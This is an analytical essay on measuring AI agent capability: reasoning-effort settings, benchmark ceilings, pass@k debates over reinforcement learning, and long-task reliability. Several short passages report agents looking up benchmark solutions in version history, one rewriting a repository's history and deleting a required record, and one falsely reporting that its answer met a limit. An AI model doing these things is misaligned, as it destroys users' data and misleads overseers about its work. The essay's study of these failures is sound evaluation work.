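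Gemini 4 Argon's small gain is partly a ceiling effect. It failed 173 of 1,200 attempts at the higher setting, and Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 121 of those failures to faults in the benchmark. Some objects were too wide or heavy for the gripper, and the checking program sometimes rejected correct results. These faults put about 10 points of the score largely out of reach. The model scored about 83% at the lower setting, so it had about 7 points left to gain, and it gained 2.3. By the same rough calculation, Opus 5.5 had about 20 points left to gain and gained 14.6.

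The ceiling therefore explains much of the contrast between the two models, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from a difference in how much each model thinks at its lower setting, or from chance. The 95% confidence interval extends about two points on either side of Gemini 4 Argon's score, so a gain of 2.3 points is only slightly larger than the margin of error.

An evaluator can check for a ceiling by looking at the tasks a model fails at the lower effort setting. If most of them are faulty or need something that thinking can't provide, the test can't show much benefit from more effort, however good the model is.

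### When thinking replaces action

More thinking can also make an agent worse if it acts less as a result. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models work in small teams. In each of 240 tasks, a scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by holding back a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Each model ran every test three times, and only tasks it could solve alone counted towards its score.

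Six of the models ran both at the lightest reasoning setting available and at high effort:

| Model | Lightest setting | High effort | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 82.2 | +5.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 78.7 | +4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 79.4 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | +2.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 56.1 | −3.7 |

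The changes are computed from unrounded scores. In a test that paired each model's results task by task, every change except Sonnet 5.5's was unlikely to be due to chance.

At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance fell most on tasks that require initiative, where the team needs something that nobody has asked for. In one such task, a supplier announces a price rise while a colleague who has planned a large order is on leave. An agent can save the team money by finding the order in the shared queue and placing it early. On the initiative tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro could solve alone at both effort settings, its success rate fell from 52% to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more text per run but made only 54 tool calls instead of 89. Wu and colleagues conclude that it concentrated on its assigned work and read less of the shared workspace, so it missed the problem.

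Higher effort doesn't always reduce the number of actions. Sun and colleagues found that, on SWE-Bench Pro tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at the top setting. If tool calls fall at higher effort, an evaluator has good reason to read some of the failed runs.

The overall teamwork scores also combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. High effort raised the six models' success on initiative tasks by 8.4 points on average, although Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse. But all six did 0.3 to 11.7 points worse on tasks where a teammate pushes for a worse deal and threatens to leave. Opus 5.5 gave in to the teammate in 90% of these runs at the lightest setting and 96% at high effort. A test with more negotiations and fewer initiative tasks could have shown an overall loss for several models.

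### Gains from looking up the answer

Some of the measured benefit of high effort comes from agents finding existing solutions. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's version history could contain the fix the agent was supposed to write. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting.

They then deleted the history, blocked most internet access and ran the same 44 tasks again. In the original version, Sol's score rose from 61.4% on low to 77.3% at the top setting. In the corrected version, it was 59.1% at both. The gain from the lowest thinking level to the highest shrank for all eight models, from an average of about 26 points to about 8.

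The corrected version may understate the value of thinking, because blocking the internet could also prevent legitimate research and because Sol still wasted effort trying to look up the answer online on 68.2% of tasks at the top setting. Even so, an evaluator who ran only the original version would have mistaken much of this searching for better programming.

### Tasks solved at low effort and lost at high effort

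A model can score higher overall and still fail tasks it solved before. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from high to extra high, the top setting they tested, it solved five new Terminal-Bench tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost at least one task on this test between their lowest and highest settings.

With one run per task, chance would cause many such losses. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and do the reverse just as often. For Sol, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen more than half the time if the two settings were equally good.

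To reduce the role of chance, Sun and colleagues also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if the agent solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. All five models still lost at least one task with every step up in effort. On one step, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve.

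Four runs don't remove chance from the hardest tasks, however. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each run, it will solve it at least once in four runs at one setting and fail all four at the other 18% of the time:

(1 − 0.7⁴) × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.18

A split as uneven as Sonnet 5's would occur about a third of the time even if both settings were equally good. Sun and colleagues say the losses occur at rates comparable to chance.

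In their experiment with second attempts on DeepSWE, Sol solved 79.9% of tasks when both attempts were on extra high, and 76.8% when the first was on low and the second on extra high. The other four models also did better with two attempts at the higher setting. If low effort could solve many tasks that high effort could not, the mixed pair should have done better. These results don't rule out a few such tasks, but they suggest that another attempt at high effort usually solves more of the remaining tasks than an attempt at low effort would.

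Some individual losses do have a clear cause. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository. At maximum effort it did more checking than at the lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the test's checker found that it did not. Both models passed these tasks at lower effort. Each ran only once per setting, so we can't tell whether the higher setting made those mistakes more likely.

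Extra checking is one of the clearest changes in behaviour at higher effort, but it doesn't always lead to success. Between Claude Sonnet 5's lowest and highest thinking levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The difference may be partly because an agent close to a solution has more to check.

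The highest effort setting therefore doesn't always show the most a model can do. Kimi K3 scored 80.9% on Terminal-Bench at high effort and 73.0% at max, although the gap may be due to chance. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance can try several settings on practice tasks, then use the best one for the real test. Choosing the setting from the test results would inflate the score, because the top-scoring setting is often the one that benefited most from chance.

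## New ability or more reliable use of an old one

Suppose a base model completes 30% of a set of tasks and its reasoning-trained version completes 60%. The training may have taught the model to do tasks the base model could never do, or it may only have made the model succeed more often at tasks the base model could already do occasionally. One run per task can't distinguish these explanations, because either would raise the average score. Researchers usually give both models many attempts at each problem to find out, but they still disagree about which explanation is right.

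### Counting many attempts

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96. Someone who sees only one attempt will usually conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

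A trained model can score far above its base model at k = 1 (one attempt per problem) and below it at k = 64. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its trained version solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 54%. The base model catches up at about 18 attempts, and at 64 it leads 96% to 60%.

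In practice, researchers make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four attempts and one success, pass@2 is 1 − C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 1 − 3/6, or 50%. No number of failures proves that a model can never solve a problem. After 256 failures in a row, a true success rate of about 1% is still plausible.

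### The argument that training adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to argue that reasoning training, as developers then practised it, doesn't take a model beyond its base. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If training adds a new ability, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.
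2. Given that many attempts, base models solve at least as many problems as their trained versions.
3. The reasoning in the trained models' answers is reasoning that the base models were already likely to write.
4. Training therefore makes correct answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Yue and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks. They compared each pretrained model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, usually allowing each model between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested a few models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

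The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 edition of the mathematics contest used to test R1, two other trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind too.

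Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821 new problems as training went on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model had lost the equivalent of about 43 problems when given 256 attempts at each. But the loss was tiny at first, and it didn't occur with every training method. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three matched the base model or did slightly better on the same problems, and all six did slightly better on an easier set. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve than that training always narrows it.

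The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 contest, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these.

Contest answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model making a thousand attempts could get some right by luck. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced valid working for five of the six of these contest problems they could judge. The programming results are a further check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

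The claim about reasoning paths has the weakest evidence. That evidence is based on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. Yue and colleagues took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two contest problems and calculated their perplexity under the base model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model was quite likely to write text of this kind.

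Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisive choices, and the base model makes each correctly half the time. It would then make all 20 correctly about once in a million attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an analysis in which training materially changed fewer than 3% of token positions, always in favour of a token already among the base model's top five. Even changes this small could make a solution common when the base model would almost never reach it.

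Distillation, in which a model learns from the written answers of a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Their method can therefore detect a wider range of solvable problems when one exists. The comparison between training methods is uneven, however, because distillation brings in knowledge from a much larger model.

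A later experiment found the same pattern in a newer Qwen model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, but the base model scored higher with 64 attempts. It calls the answer "decisive", which is too strong for one small test that cost about three dollars.

### Harder problems, teachers and longer training

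Ordinary reasoning training can't use problems the base model can't solve, because a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Several replies to Yue and colleagues describe ways around this limit.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles in an invented programming language, based on an old game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at every one of 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below roughly 0.02%. Rewarding only complete solutions during training produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose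 suddenly, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles.

This model had no teacher to copy from, so reinforcement learning can take a model from almost never solving a kind of problem to always solving it. But the training needed partial credit and hundreds of closely related puzzles. In a separate test of transfer, models did well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

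In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found which problems a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the average pass@256 score 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, but they failed to solve 38 problems that the base models had solved.

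These results don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. The teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to help, and Cai and colleagues don't report a version with the teacher but no reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores also look wrong. One base model, a distilled reasoning model, solved only 15.2% of a standard problem set on the first attempt, while an older model without reasoning training solved 49.8%. If a length limit was cutting off the distilled model's answers, some of the apparent new ability may just be learning to finish within the limit.

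A fall in the total can also hide gains on individual problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved in one of eight training attempts probably already has a pass@256 score close to 100%. More training on it can't raise that score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so leave it unable to solve other problems. When they followed individual problems through training, some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable.

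Some of those changes will be chance. If a model's ability hasn't changed and it solves a problem once across two sets of 256 attempts, that success is as likely to fall in the second set as in the first. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model must go from no successes on a problem to at least five before the change is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Their training method, which concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, raised pass@256 on the 2025 contest from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger problem sets, the gain was 0.4 percentage points or less. They have a good argument that a falling total doesn't rule out new abilities, but only weak evidence that their method adds many.

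*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that in a project called ProRL, prolonged training kept widening the range of solvable problems on some difficult tasks, while the gains levelled off on others. Together, the replies refute the idea that reinforcement learning can never add an ability, but they don't overturn Yue and colleagues' findings about the ordinary training they tested. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they are a poor guide to how much new ability a large developer's training adds.

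### Repeated attempts by agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that training a model through many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce abilities that their single-answer training did not. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a search tool. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt. The search limit matters because some questions need searches in sequence. For example, an agent looking for the nationality of a film's director has to identify the director before it can search for their nationality, and more one-search attempts can't replace that second search.

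On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of interaction, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. On a single attempt the trained model was slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training added abilities but made the model somewhat less reliable. But the trained model solved only five questions that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five if the models were equally good. A question also counted as solved if just one of the 64 attempts succeeded.

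*KARL* (2026) reports a much larger gain for a search agent. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than its base model's best in 16. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new ability, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked the ability. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will miss it in 16 attempts about 85% of the time. If training raises that chance to 50%, the agent will solve the problem within two attempts 75% of the time. Training could therefore produce the same result entirely by making rare successes common.

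The value of a rare success also depends on whether anyone can recognise it. A researcher with an answer key can pick the one correct solution out of 64, but a user without the key is left with 64 candidates. Agents often face a harder problem because their actions have lasting effects. An agent can't unsend an email to a customer, and a few failed logins may lock an account. In such work, the success rate on the first attempt matters most. But if the agent can practise on a copy and run a reliable test, as it often can in programming, a 5% success rate may be enough for someone willing to pay for many attempts.

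### Fifty steps without a mistake

On long tasks, better reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps and a single error makes the run fail. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

The weaker agent can do every step, but it would need about 134 attempts to have an even chance of completing the task once. In a set of ten runs, it would have about a 95% chance of failing every time, while the stronger agent would succeed about six times. The stronger agent has gained an autonomous capability through reliability alone, without being able to do any new step.

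*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on simple steps a model can already do can build complex chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. On this view, both sides of the dispute can be partly right, because using old steps more reliably can produce a long solution that the base model would practically never reach.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a general rule for how many steps an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that the agent completes with probability s is:

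H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the agent's score on a test of single steps, but it makes the task it has an even chance of completing ten times as long.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to METR's tasks, using minutes of human working time in place of steps. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fits the data well. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's fitted curves put the ratio between four and six, so a constant failure rate is only an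 approximation.

### When errors cluster or the agent repairs them

The steps in real tasks aren't independent. An agent may know one programming language well and another badly, so its errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right on half of its 50-step tasks and 81% on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but it now completes about 30% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the 99% group. Average step accuracy can therefore badly underestimate what an agent can do.

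The experimental evidence on long tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster with task length than it would if each step succeeded or failed independently, and suggests that agents tend to persist in an error once they have made it. Some models fit this pattern. One Qwen model solved 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks four times as long, when independent steps would predict about 33%. However, the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the fall to 34% that the same calculation predicts.

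*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found a gentler decline than would occur if steps were independent and equally hard. In tests with 2 to 32 steps, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled, rather than by more than half. Pooling several models may make the decline look gentler than it is for any one of them. The experiment suggests that the number of dependent steps matters more than the amount of text an agent must track, since limiting that text made success fall faster.

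The other assumption, that an agent can't repair its mistakes, is often wrong too. Repairs matter even more here than in the earlier twenty-step example. An agent that gets 90% of steps right the first time and fixes nine errors in ten completes the 50-step task about 60% of the time, the same as an agent with 99% first-time accuracy that repairs nothing. But some errors are permanent. If one in ten of the first agent's errors can't be undone, it can't succeed more than about 60% of the time, even if it fixes all the others.

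A longer run can help when an agent can repair its mistakes. *Odysseys* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5% of the long web tasks in a test within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. The extra steps gave the agent time to finish more of the same tasks, and its efficiency barely changed.

To test whether a gain comes from a new ability, an evaluator can start the base model from several points in the trained model's successful runs. If the base model can usually do the next step from each point, the gain is probably in reliability. If it repeatedly fails at one step, even after many attempts, training may have added a new ability. Zhai and colleagues tried a related method, giving each model the search results from the other's successful runs and having it write the answer. The swaps changed accuracy by less than two points, which was within the noise, so the researchers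 couldn't tell whether the gain came from better searching or better use of the results.

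## Separating reasoning training from everything else that changed

Even if a new model is clearly a better agent than the old one, reasoning training may not be the reason. Developers rarely change one thing at a time, so a release that adds reasoning training may also have a newer pretrained model, more instruction data and a lot of practice with tools. The cause matters for predicting the next model, because if most of the gain came from practice with tools, more training on math problems probably won't produce a similar gain.

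### Other changes that raise an agent's score

A new pretrained model may recall more facts, write better code and make fewer mistakes at each step, which adds up over a long task. It may also improve more from reasoning training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and ended up stronger, and the same pattern appeared when they trained a model on mathematics. If a developer changes the pretrained model and adds reasoning training in one release, part of the gain may come from how the two changes interact.

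More instruction data can teach a model to follow the scaffold's rules. In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) told each agent to put its final answer after a particular marker. GPT-5 always did so, but DeepSeek-V3 did on only 82% of tasks. A scaffold that can't find the answer may record a failure even if the agent has solved the problem, so better instruction training could raise the score without improving reasoning.

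Practice with tools can have a large effect. When Yu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen instruction model a code interpreter, its score on the 2024 mathematics contest fell from 63.3% to 17.9%. After they fine-tuned it on recorded tool use and applied reinforcement learning with the interpreter, it scored 72.6%. An evaluator who tested the model only with the interpreter would have seen a gain of 55 points, but about 45 of those points only recovered what the model had lost when it was first given the tool.

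A later knowledge cutoff, the date a model's training data ends, helps with tasks that involve recent software. A model that has read a library's current documentation may fix an error in one step, while an older model has to find the solution by trial and error.

Newer training data is also more likely to contain items from the test, because people discuss public tests online and post solutions. An agent might then remember which file contains a bug instead of finding it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on an open model, describes how the company searched the training data for runs of words from the questions and answers in its school and university tests, and removed the matching material. This method can miss reworded copies, and outsiders can't use it when the training data is secret.

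Finally, a reasoning model usually thinks for longer than its base model. Extra thinking helped in most of the experiments with reasoning effort, but *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that turning thinking on made three Qwen models worse at choosing tools. If the base model runs without thinking and the new model runs with it, the evaluator measures the effects of training and thinking time together.

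### Uncertain parentage

Outsiders often don't know which model a reasoning model came from. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o, but called this its most speculative pair, because OpenAI could easily have built o3 from GPT-4.1.

The choice of base model strongly affects how much o3 seems to have gained as an agent. Its time horizon was about 12 times as long as GPT-4o's, but it beat GPT-4.1 in only 8 of Kapoor and colleagues' 14 comparisons. These results come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but anyone who used GPT-4o as the base would probably credit reasoning training with some improvements that GPT-4.1 already had.

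Claude 3.7 Sonnet presents a similar problem. Anthropic described the model with extended thinking off as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Epoch AI took this to mean that 3.7 is the October 2024 version of 3.5 with some reasoning training, but admitted that this was "reading some tea leaves". "Upgraded" could also refer to new pretraining data or much more practice with tools.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training either. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from a version of R1 built on an older model, V2.5. V3 had therefore already learned from a reasoning model's answers, and the comparison leaves out any reasoning ability it gained that way. The same problem applies to comparing the two models' agent scores.

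### Compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much reasoning training is worth in pretraining compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the base model's pretraining compute to get the same rise in score. Epoch AI calculates it in four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
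2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute used to train the base model.

For example, suppose the fitted curve is:

score = σ(b · log₁₀(C/C₀))

Here C is the training compute, C₀ is the compute at which a model scores 50%, and b is the slope. The base model was trained with C₀, so it scores 50%, and its reasoning-trained version scores 75%. If b is 1.1, the curve reaches 75% at ten times C₀, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10x.

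The result depends heavily on the slope, which has to be estimated from a small number of models. The same two scores would give a gain of about 24x with a slope of 0.8 and about 5x with a slope of 1.6. The gain also depends on the starting score. With the original slope, going from 50% to 55% is a gain of about 1.5x, while going from 90% to 95% is a gain of almost 5x.

Epoch AI estimated that o1 had a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Its estimates for other OpenAI models, two mathematics tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were broadly similar, between 1x and 100x with a central estimate of around 10x. The gain can vary a lot between tests of the same model. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on a mock mathematics contest as on GPQA Diamond.

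If the central estimate is right, reasoning training was a major advance on these tests, because it added less than 20% to training compute and improved results as much as a tenfold increase might have otherwise. But the larger estimates are hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many times larger than the biggest so far.

Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from thinking time. It first compared 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking off, then measured how much 3.7 improved with thinking on. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a 10x gain means about 3.2x from each.

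Epoch AI has serious doubts about these figures. The split depends on how long the model thinks, since larger thinking budgets tended to produce larger gains. Turning off extended thinking doesn't fully isolate the effect of training, because 3.7 still writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5. Some of the gain attributed to training may therefore come from working through problems at greater length.

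Improvements in pretraining can also bias the estimate. If the larger models in a family also had better data and methods, the fitted curve will be too steep because it includes gains from those changes as well as from compute. The calculation then finds too little extra compute and underestimates the gain. If o1 had other improvements over GPT-4o, the method overestimates the gain from reasoning by including their effects. Epoch AI also warns that it had little data, that some test items may have leaked, and that its pairings of models are open to dispute.

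### Why exam gains don't measure agent gains

The main estimates all come from question-and-answer tests, so they can't show how much pretraining would produce the same improvement in an agent. Epoch AI also examined a wider range of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of those with scores for both kinds of model. But it notes that benchmarks tend to use questions with clear, checkable answers, and reasoning models do best on those.

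Zhu and colleagues tested how much changes when the same problem becomes an agent task. They took grade-school mathematics problems and moved each fact needed for the solution into a separate document. The agent received only the question and had to search a database for the facts. They kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given all the documents, so the mathematics was easy for a good model.

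GPT-5 solved 67% of the agent tasks, about 33 points lower than its score when given the documents from the start. Some models dropped far more. DeepSeek-V3 fell by up to 80 points, to 19%. It averaged less than one search per task, while GPT-5 averaged ten. Two models could therefore score almost equally well when given the documents but very differently as agents, mainly because one kept searching.

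This experiment can't measure the effect of reasoning training because it doesn't include both a base model and its reasoning-trained version. Zhu and colleagues left out R1 because its tool-use format was different. But the results show that a 10x gain on science questions could come with a much smaller or much larger gain on agent tasks.

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain for agents would be hard because the older, smaller models needed to fit the curve complete very few long tasks. Later models in the same family may also have had more practice with tools, in which case an evaluator fitting the curve would mistake the effects of that practice for effects of compute.

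### Training and thinking time in a two-by-two table

Even with a perfect experiment, an evaluator may not be able to say how much of a gain comes from training and how much from thinking time. Take an invented pair of models, each tested with short and long thinking:

| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 20% | 24% |
| Reasoning-trained model | 28% | 40% |

Training adds 8 points with short thinking and 16 with long thinking. Longer thinking adds 4 points to the base model and 12 to the trained one. The total difference between the base model with short thinking and the trained model with long thinking is 20 points, and there are two equally good ways to divide it:

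- Add training first, then longer thinking: 8 points from training and 12 from thinking.
- Add longer thinking first, then training: 4 points from thinking and 16 from training.

Training seems to account for 40% of the gain in one calculation and 80% in the other. The difference comes from 8 points that appear only when the model has both, which statisticians call an interaction:

40 − 28 − 24 + 20 = 8

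This could happen if the training teaches the model to use a longer chain of reasoning well. The base model can write just as much, but it benefits little from the extra text. Those 8 points depend on both the training and the longer reasoning, so there is no meaningful way to divide them between the two.

An evaluator could average the two calculations and attribute 12 points to training and 8 to thinking, but this split is only a convention. Using odds instead of percentage points doesn't help here, because training multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 with short thinking and 2.1 with long thinking.

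Epoch AI's even split for Claude uses only three of the four cells. The comparison adds the training first and then extended thinking, so any interaction between the two counts towards thinking time. The other order would require running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking, which it didn't have. An evaluator could try to approximate the missing cell by making the older model write more, as Epoch AI did with GPT-4o, though that may not produce the same kind of thinking.

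An interaction is also harder to measure than an ordinary gain, because the errors in all four scores affect it. With 100 tasks in each cell and independent results, the 8-point interaction would have a standard error of about 9 points. Running the same tasks in all four cells would usually reduce the standard error, but the evaluator would still need many tasks.

The table also doubles with each added factor, to eight cells with tool-use training and 16 with a new pretrained model. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with two of these factors, which tests Qwen3.5 models with thinking on and off and then fine-tunes them on records of tool use. Outsiders can run this kind of experiment on open models, but for a closed product they can usually test only one or two of the cells.

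The evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the scores in every cell they can test, without dividing up the gain. For a safety decision, the comparison with long thinking usually matters most, because users who want the best results will choose that setting.

### Models trained from the same base

The best way to rule out differences in pretraining is to compare models that share a pretrained model. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) lists five public pairs of thinking and non-thinking models matched in family and size, including Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. It also compares a reasoning model with its pretrained model, but doesn't classify that as a clean pair.

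Model names can be confusing even in a controlled comparison. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) describes two pairs of models, each pair from a single base. Both Olmo 3.1 models have 32 billion parameters. For the Qwen3 pair, the setup description lists an 80-billion-parameter thinking model and a 30-billion-parameter instruction model, which would make a shared base very unlikely. But the results tables list a thinking model with 30 billion parameters, so the larger number is probably a mistake.

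Ozeki and colleagues used these pairs to test how models judge short arguments. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if it did, there would be a blue car outside. The argument is valid in classical logic, but most people would reject it. The Qwen thinking model rejected arguments that are formally valid but sound wrong 2.5% of the time, while the instruction model, told to reason step by step, rejected them 66.7% of the time. The gap was smaller for Olmo, at 22.5% for the thinking model and 42.5% for the instruction model.

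Most of this difference seems to come from how the models interpreted the question. When told to use strict formal logic, the Qwen models gave the formal answer in 99% and 98% of the cases where logic and intuition conflict, and the Olmo models each did so in about 92%. Reasoning training may therefore change a model's default interpretation without making it much better or worse at the task. An agent given vague instructions could gain or lose points for the same reason.

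These experiments didn't involve tools. Even when a reasoning model and its counterpart share a pretrained model, the developer usually trains them on different instruction data, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of that data.

### A reasoning stage tested on agent tasks

Yandex ran a closer test of what a reasoning stage does for an agent. It took its 80-billion-parameter model before and after a stage of training on reasoning, gave both versions the same fine-tuning, and tested them as agents:

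| Test | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 31.0% | 54.2% | +23.2 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 15.7% | 23.6% | +7.9 |
| DeepPlanning (travel) | 15.8% | 20.8% | +5.0 |
| Tau2 (customer service) | 69.1% | 73.8% | +4.7 |
| DeepPlanning (shopping) | 26.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 67.8% | 69.2% | +1.4 |

Both versions shared the same pretrained model, later fine-tuning and tests, which rules out most of the usual alternative explanations. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is far too large to be chance. The gain on BFCL is tiny, which suggests that the stage helped much less with writing correct tool commands than with fixing software.

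The stage also included practice with tools, so the gains can't all be due to reasoning. Yandex had earlier tried the stage without tool data. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the resulting model did much worse than a smaller Qwen model on most agent tests, and adding tool data substantially narrowed the gap. Separating the two effects would require comparing the version without tool data to the model before the stage, but Yandex reports only the comparison with Qwen.

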